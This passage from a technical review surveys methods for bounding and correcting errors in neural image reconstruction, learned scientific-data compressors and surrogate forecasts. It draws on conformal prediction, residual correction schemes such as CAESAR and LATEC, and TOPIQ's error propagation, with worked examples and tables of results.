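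The researchers tested the method on noisy photographs of faces, randomly splitting them into calibration and test images 10,000 times. With a target of 95%, the bounds held 95.0% of the time for each of four quality measures. The bounds also followed each image's true quality much more closely than a single bound for all images could.

The bound can be used to decide when to stop a scan. In a simulated MRI scan, the machine kept taking measurements until the bound on DISTS, a measure that matches radiologists' ratings well, reached an acceptable level. Scans were on average about four times as fast as a full scan, compared with twice as fast using a fixed bound. But among the scans accepted this way, the bounds held 93.2% of the time instead of 95%. Stopping once the bound is acceptable favours cases where it is too optimistic, and the guarantee does not cover that selection. A similar test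 with PSNR showed no such drop.

Wen and colleagues also ran the clearest shift test in this group of studies. They calibrated the bounds for 90% coverage using only slices from the centre of the knee, then tested them on slices progressively nearer the edge. Coverage stayed well above 90% throughout for DISTS and for SSIM, which measures structural similarity. It declined slightly for LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features, and fell below 90% for PSNR only beyond the seventh of ten steps. They conclude that the bounds are quite robust to small shifts.

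The shift was small because the reconstruction and generative networks had both trained on slices from all parts of the knee, and only the calibration data were mismatched to the test slices. A network given a new kind of image may instead produce 32 plausible images that are all wrong in the same way. The researchers would not apply bounds calibrated on knees to brains without recalibrating.

Their 2024 paper bounds the output of a later analysis instead. For knee scans, it gives an interval for the probability of a meniscus tear that a classifier would report from the true image. A wide interval means the shortened scan could have changed the diagnosis, but the interval does not show whether the classifier is right.

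### Trusted regions and invented features

Another option is to mark the parts of an image that a viewer can rely on. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, enlarge a photograph several times with a diffusion model and measure how much the results vary around each pixel. The trusted region M contains the pixels whose variation is below a threshold, and calibration sets that threshold so that

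E[max over p in M of D_p] ≤ α,

where D_p is the difference between the enlarged and true images around pixel *p*. The guarantee concerns the worst error in the region, which suits small, serious mistakes much better than a share of pixels does. It still limits only the average of that worst error over many images.

In tests on photographs, the measured error stayed just below the chosen level, but this required a large untrusted area, especially when human annotators judged which differences mattered. Measuring blurred colour differences instead made that area smaller. The guarantee is also loose. The paper proves only that the PSNR inside the trusted region averages more than −20 log₁₀ α, which is 20 dB for α = 0.1.

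Adame and colleagues prove a limited form of robustness to bad calibration data. If *m* of the calibration images resemble the new image and *l* come from anywhere else, such as the model's training set, the limit rises from α to

α × (m + l + 1)/(m + 1).

With 100 good images and 10 bad ones, the limit rises by only about 10%. Under a complete distribution shift, *m* = 0, and with 99 calibration images the limit becomes 100α. This is at least as large as the largest error the measure allows, so it guarantees nothing.

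Calibration shrinks the trusted region until the average worst error on familiar data is acceptable. This compensates for mistakes that the diffusion model repeats in every run, but not when the data is unfamiliar.

*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) looks for invented features instead of wrong pixels. It uses wavelets, which split an image into small patterns of different sizes and positions, and calibrates an interval for the strength of each pattern. A pattern's score is the amount by which its error exceeds the interval. Calculating the score requires the true image, so CHEM can compare models on test data but cannot warn a receiver about a new reconstruction.

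On one galaxy image, the CHEM maps concentrated on about 2% of the area, while a map of conformal pixel intervals spread over 98%. This comparison favours CHEM because its maps use the true error and the pixel intervals do not. The researchers also tested the networks on galaxy images with more or less blur than expected. A small network with about 22,000 parameters had a similar mean squared error to a U-Net with 7.8 million but a much lower CHEM score, so two models can have similar error under a shift while one invents more structure.

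### Intervals for latent forecasts

*Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics* (Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a model that forecasts how cloud droplets merge into rain. The model, an autoencoder with a predictor network, compresses a distribution over 64 droplet sizes into three latent numbers, adds the total mass of water as a fourth, and advances all four for ten minutes in steps of ten seconds. The researchers calibrate separate intervals for the reconstruction, the latent forecast and the decoded forecast at each time step.

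They compare split conformal prediction with CV+, which trains the model 20 times, each time leaving out a different twentieth of the data and collecting the model's errors on it.

| | 90% target, split | 90% target, CV+ | 99% target, split | 99% target, CV+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 87.7 ± 4.3 | 89.0 ± 3.1 | 97.3 ± 2.2 | 98.3 ± 1.4 |
| Latent forecast | 86.9 ± 11.8 | 91.1 ± 13.0 | 96.5 ± 12.5 | 98.0 ± 12.7 |
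| Decoded forecast | 87.4 ± 4.6 | 90.5 ± 3.6 | 97.5 ± 1.9 | 98.5 ± 1.3 |

*Measured coverage in percent, with the standard deviation across variables and time steps, from Katona and colleagues.*

The small shortfalls are unsurprising, because with about 124 calibration samples and 124 test samples, the coverage of a single variable would vary by nearly four points by chance. The spread for the latent forecast is much larger. The researchers attribute it to greater variation in the quality of latent predictions, but the cause may instead be failures at a single time step. At the 99% target, the median coverage was 98.4% or higher, so a standard deviation above 12 points can only come from a few cases with coverage near zero. Zero coverage for all four variables at one of the 61 time steps would affect 4 of the 244 combinations of variable and step, which alone would give a standard deviation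 of about 12.5 points. The starting step is the obvious candidate, because there the latent forecast equals the true latent and the interval has no width, so a tiny rounding difference would count as a miss. If so, the latent intervals were about as reliable as the others.

The reconstruction intervals stayed roughly the same width over time, while the intervals for the decoded forecasts widened almost linearly. Katona and colleagues conclude that improving the autoencoder would probably help more than improving the predictor. Separating these two sources of error is the most useful part of the method for someone developing such a model.

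This method gives limited warning because it assigns every cloud an interval of the same width at a given time step and droplet size. The study includes no shifted data. Calibrating on complete forecasts accounts for how errors build up, but only at the rate seen in calibration. In the earlier example, where a shift raised the error bound after 50 steps from 0.18 to 4.2, such an interval would not widen.

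### Applying the methods to a codec

None of these studies tests a learned codec. The same mathematics would apply, because a codec's receiver also has incomplete data and a network that fills in the rest. Calibration would be easier, since it needs only images to compress rather than complete MRI scans. Each bit rate would need its own calibration, as each MRI acceleration does.

Some of the methods would suit codecs better than others. A diffusion decoder can already produce several reconstructions from one file, so the trusted regions of Adame and colleagues would need more decoding time but no new network. The quality bounds need a set of plausible originals, which an ordinary decoder does not supply. Pixel intervals need extra networks at the receiver, but each runs only once.

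When the kind of image is known, the most practical protection against a shift is to calibrate separately for each kind, which takes surprisingly few examples. With 25 screenshots, the 24th smallest of their errors gives a valid 90% limit for new screenshots from the same source, although the coverage from any one set of 25 could easily be five percentage points above or below the average. The calibration screenshots cannot be the ones that Zhang and colleagues' method would use to adapt the codec, because the errors on those would be too small. The receiver would also have to know that the file contains a screenshot. For a kind of image that nobody anticipated, there is no calibration set, so the receiver would keep reporting the interval for photographs.

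## Measuring and correcting the error before the original is discarded

A sender that still has the original needs no calibration set, because it can run the decoder, measure the error and store a correction wherever the error exceeds a limit. The error then stays within the limit however unusual the data are, but the corrections take extra bits and the check takes computing time.

The closed prediction loop for weather data does this one time step at a time. Other designs correct the output of an ordinary autoencoder.

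### Compressing what the autoencoder got wrong

Write r = x − x̂ for the autoencoder's residual. In the simplest hybrid design, the sender gives r to a conventional error-bounded compressor such as SZ3, which produces an approximation r̂ within ε of r at every point. The receiver adds r̂ to the autoencoder's output, leaving an error of

x − (x̂ + r̂) = r − r̂,

which is never larger than ε. The autoencoder's accuracy affects only the number of bits that r̂ takes.

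That number can be large when an autoencoder adds blotches to a smooth but unfamiliar field. SZ3 works best on smooth data, and the residual contains the blotches, so it may take more bits than the field itself. *Neural Residual Modeling for Scientific Data Compression Under Guaranteed Error Bounds* (Majumder, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early hybrid called AE-SZ deals with this. For each block of data, AE-SZ compares the autoencoder's prediction with a conventional one and uses the better of the two.

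*LATEC* shows that when a compressor can choose a conventional predictor instead of its network, a useless network need not make the file much larger. Its compressor uses a small network, trained only on synthetic fields, to predict each value from values already decoded. On a smooth field from S3D, a combustion simulation, the network alone needed 8.7 times as many bits as SZ3. Letting the compressor switch to simple interpolation cut the total by 90%, to slightly below SZ3's. Over 13 scientific fields, the full compressor used 18.1% fewer bits than SZ3 on average, and 13.1% more in the worst case.

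### Adding coefficients until each block passes

The guaranteed autoencoder, described in *Attention Based Machine Learning Methods for Data Reduction with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024), corrects whole blocks instead of single points. The sender runs principal component analysis on the residuals of all the blocks, which gives a set of perpendicular patterns, the columns of a matrix U. For each block whose residual r is longer than the limit τ, the sender computes the coefficients c = Uᵀr, which measure how much of each pattern the residual contains. It stores the largest coefficient in rounded form, adds that much of the corresponding pattern to the reconstruction, and measures the error again. It repeats this with the next largest coefficient, and so on, until the error is within τ.

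Take a block of four temperatures, 14, 12, 9 and 8, which the autoencoder returns as 10, 9, 8 and 8. The residual is (4, 3, 1, 0), and its length is √26, or about 5.1. Let the limit be 1.5 and the patterns be

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1).

The coefficients are then 4, 3, 0 and 1. The sender uses rounding bins 1.5 wide, so it stores the 4 as three bins, or 4.5. This leaves an error of √(0.5² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2, which is still too large. It then stores the 3 as exactly two bins. The error falls to √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1, and the block passes. The receiver gets 13.75, 12.75, 8.75 and 8.75. The correction for this block is the integers 3 and 2, plus a short code identifying their patterns.

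The bin width *b* must be limited because rounding can change each coefficient by up to b/2. If a block needs all M patterns, the error can reach (b/2)√M, so *CAESAR* (2025), a paper on a later compressor of this type, requires b ≤ 2τ/√M. In the example, the widest safe bin is 1.5.

Now suppose the autoencoder makes errors three times as large on an unfamiliar block, so the residual is (12, 9, 3, 0). The sender has to store three coefficients, as 8, 6 and 2 bins, and these larger numbers take more bits, but the block still passes. The sender also derives the patterns from the new residuals and transmits them, so they suit the new data.

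### Shift as a falling compression ratio

As in the closed loop, a shift now makes the file larger instead of less accurate. Suppose that for 200 MB of familiar data, the autoencoder's codes take 1 MB and the corrections take another 1 MB, which gives a compression ratio of 100. If the corrections grow to 9 MB on unfamiliar data, the ratio falls to 20.

Some familiar data are also hard to compress, so a low compression ratio does not prove a distribution shift. Majumder and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of three simulations and measured how much storage the corrections took.

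| | E3SM (climate) | JHTDB (turbulence) | S3D (combustion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 7.3 GB | 6 GB | 50 MB |
| Autoencoder's codes | 25.6 MB | 18.9 MB | 0.215 MB |
| Corrections | 10.2 MB | 146.7 MB | 0.042 MB |
| Corrections after a second network | 4.2 MB | 107.0 MB | 0.018 MB |

*Storage with a root-mean-square error limit of 0.2% of the data's range, not counting the networks' weights, from Majumder and colleagues.*

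Corrections made up 89% of the turbulence file and 29% of the climate file, even though each autoencoder had trained on the same simulation it compressed. A sender checking for a shift in the data should therefore compare the size of the corrections with their usual size for that kind of data.

The second network in the table predicts the residual from the reconstruction alone, leaving less to correct. The network itself takes up 7.3 MB, so it is worthwhile for the turbulence data, where it saved 39.7 MB, but not for this amount of climate data, where it saved 6 MB. A smaller version of 0.46 MB saved 3.2 MB on the climate data, a net gain. For tighter limits, Majumder and colleagues cite a newer method that stores the rounded residual itself and codes it by predicting each value from its neighbours, much as conventional compressors do. Its compression ratios were 30–60% higher than the guaranteed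 autoencoder's.

### Simulations missing from the training data

*CAESAR* gives the clearest measurement of how much unfamiliar data reduces compression under a fixed error limit. The researchers trained its networks on weather, ocean and fluid-flow data, then tested them on E3SM, S3D and JHTDB, with and without further training on each. On S3D, a combustion dataset, further training raised the compression ratio about eightfold at the same error. Without that training, the compressed data was therefore about eight times as large.

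The loss was smaller on the climate data, where the original networks achieved more than twice SZ3's compression ratio and further training raised this to more than three times. The smaller loss fits with the training data, which included the ERA5 weather archive but no combustion data. However, the description of the further training mentions no separate test frames, so part of the gain may have come from training on the same data the networks compressed.

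CAESAR's advantage over SZ3 also depended on the error limit. When the permitted error was 0.01% of the data's range or less, CAESAR compressed about as well as conventional compressors because the corrections took up more of the file.

*LATEC* reports a much worse result for CAESAR's released networks. They failed to run on five of 13 fields. On the other eight, they needed 5 to 66 times as many bits as SZ3 for the same maximum error, and 2.5 to 27 times as many for the same PSNR. *LATEC* attributes the poor results to error limits much tighter than those CAESAR was designed for. Unfamiliar data may also have contributed, but can't fully explain them. On a cloud field from a hurricane simulation, CAESAR needed about eight times as many bits as SZ3 for the same maximum error, although its training data included other variables from what appears to be the same simulation. The test also treated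 one spatial dimension as time in some of the three-dimensional snapshots it gave CAESAR.

*EVOLVE* (2026) trains a single compressor on 6,376 three-dimensional fields from 21 simulations and tests it on variables and simulations that were not in the training data.

| Test field | What was new | EVOLVE | Best conventional compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | Variable | 6,047 (49.3 dB) | 2,948 (41.1 dB) |
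| Ionization front | Variable | 7,843 (47.6 dB) | 6,334 (40.1 dB) |
| Asteroid impact | Simulation | 9,803 (47.2 dB) | 2,482 (40.9 dB) |
| Turbulence | Simulation | 2,846 (45.2 dB) | 985 (40.0 dB) |

*Compression ratios, with PSNR in brackets, from EVOLVE.*

EVOLVE had a higher ratio and a higher PSNR in every case, and its lead was larger on the new simulations than on the new variables. Another test changed the physical regime, using a field with a Reynolds number of 6,400 when the training data included flow past a half-cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 160 to 640. EVOLVE compressed this field by a factor of 2,596, more than twice the ratio of any other learned method, but the paper gives no figure for conventional compressors on it. These results are good evidence that broad training helps, but they cover only simulations, and the paper says medical scans or microscope images would need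 retraining.

But EVOLVE has no error limit. Users choose a factor that scales the latents before rounding, but this controls only the average quality. Adding a guarantee could remove much of EVOLVE's advantage. The asteroid field has a billion values, and the EVOLVE file takes about 0.4 MB. If one value in a thousand broke the user's limit, and these values were scattered at random, recording their positions alone would take 1.4 MB. The compression ratio would fall to about 2,200, below SZ3's, even without counting the corrections themselves.

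### Errors that a limit still allows

The guaranteed autoencoder limits the root-mean-square error of each block, so the error in a single value can be much larger than the limit. In a block of 8 × 8 values, one value can be wrong by √64 = 8 times the limit if the other 63 are exact. If the limit applies only to a whole field of a million values, one value can be wrong by 1,000 times the limit. A user searching for the highest temperature therefore needs a limit on the error at every point.

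A quantity calculated from decompressed data can be badly wrong even if the error at every point is within a set limit. Suppose two neighbouring temperatures are 10.0 and 10.2 degrees and the limit is 0.5. Their difference, 0.2, could be anything from −0.8 to 1.2 after decompression, so heat might appear to flow the wrong way. The error in a ratio can be even larger if the denominator can come close to zero.

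If users know in advance which quantity matters, they can derive a suitable limit for each point. Suppose they need x² to within 1. An error of *e* in x changes x² by at most 2|x|e + e², so the permitted error is

e = √(x² + 1) − |x|.

This is 1 where x = 0 but only 0.05 where x = 10. *TOPIQ* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys compressors that work on this principle. MGARD protects averages and other weighted sums, cpSZ protects the points where a flow is at rest, and QPET accepts a range of formulas. All of them require the quantity to be specified when the data is compressed.

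### Error bars for a question asked later

TOPIQ is designed to estimate the error in quantities that users choose after the original is discarded. While the sender still has the original, TOPIQ measures the compression error and stores a few statistics, which take less than 0.1% as much space as the data. These include the error's average *b*, its variance *v*, and its covariance *c* with the data. When a user enters a formula, TOPIQ goes through the arithmetic operations in sequence, applying a rule for how each one changes these statistics.

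For data with mean μ, the rule for squaring gives an average error in x² of

2μb + v + 2c.

A quantity computed from the decompressed data can be wrong even when the compression error averages zero. A decoder that returns the average of the originals that could have produced a file has *b* = 0 and *c* = −*v*, so the average of *x*² comes out too low by *v*. If *x* is a velocity, the reconstructed flow has less kinetic energy than the original.

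Averaging over a region requires another rule, because errors at neighbouring points tend to be alike. TOPIQ splits the error variance into an independent part v_u and a shared part v_c. The average of *n* values then has an error variance of

v_u/n + v_c.

If 10,000 values have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.001. If 1% of the error variance is shared by all the values, that figure rises to about 0.01, ten times as large. On one cloud field, ignoring the shared part made the estimated uncertainty almost 15 times too small.

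Liu and colleagues tested TOPIQ on four datasets with three compressors and eight error limits, for quantities that included a ratio of three fields and the output of a small neural network. In 93.1% of 552 tests, the actual spread of the errors was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the predicted spread. TOPIQ bases its predictions on the measured error of the data being compressed, so unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't need that data to resemble a calibration set.

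TOPIQ's error bars are estimates, not guarantees, and it cannot handle maxima, minima or sharp thresholds. The tests used three conventional compressors and no learned ones. Most of the failures occurred on one weather dataset. Liu and colleagues trace the clearest ones to errors that were nearly independent in smooth regions but strongly related near steep gradients. TOPIQ cannot capture that difference because it uses a single measure of how closely errors are related across the whole field. Learned compressors may cause the same problem, since the learned weather models left errors clustered along coastlines and weather systems.

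### When the sender cannot check

EVOLVE took 48 seconds to encode the asteroid field on a high-end graphics card and another 48 to decode it, so decoding to check the error would double the sender's work. SZ3 took 10 seconds to encode the same field, and its error limit needs no separate check. A weak sensor, such as a camera on a Mars rover, may have enough power to run a small encoder but not the large decoder needed for a check.

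Such a sensor could occasionally send an original for someone else to check. If 5% of its pictures come out badly, 60 originals chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the bad pictures. With a compression ratio of 50, adding one original for every 100 pictures would increase the data sent by half, and collecting 60 originals would take 6,000 pictures. This could reveal a problem with the codec, but it would not correct the pictures whose originals were not sent.

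As in the closed loop, the receiver's decoder must reproduce the sender's output exactly. According to *LATEC*, its files can be decoded reliably only on the type of platform that produced them. A diffusion decoder would also need the same random numbers at both ends.

An archive that recompresses a lossy copy after discarding the original can measure the new error only against that copy. If the copy was within ε₁ of the original and the new version is within ε₂ of the copy, the total error can reach ε₁ + ε₂. The total error has no known limit if nobody recorded ε₁.

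A weather service can check tomorrow's forecast against tomorrow's measurements, although that is too late for anyone who has already acted on the forecast. Nobody can check a projection of the climate in 2100 this way soon enough for the result to help.

### Choosing a fallback

If a reconstruction fails the check, the sender can always bring the error within the limit by sending enough corrections. Raising the codec's own quality setting also uses more bits but may not work, because finer rounding cannot restore detail that the encoder has already dropped.

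When the corrections become large, a conventional codec may produce a smaller file. A sender with enough computing power can compress the data both ways and keep the smaller result, adding one bit to record the choice, so the file is never more than one bit larger than the conventional one. A sensor too weak to run the decoder could use a conventional error-bounded compressor for everything. An unfamiliar-looking input alone is not enough reason to switch to a conventional compressor, since CAESAR and EVOLVE often beat conventional compressors on new simulations when moderate errors were acceptable.

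Neither fallback helps with a predictor network's forecast, because there is no original to compress. The alternative is to run the full simulation, which avoids the network's error but has its own, and may take far longer. If it takes 1,000 times as long as the network, rerunning 1% of the forecasts this way makes the total computing time 11 times as long. Users could choose the forecasts with the highest uncertainty scores, but they should also rerun some at random, because the scores may miss a shift in the data.
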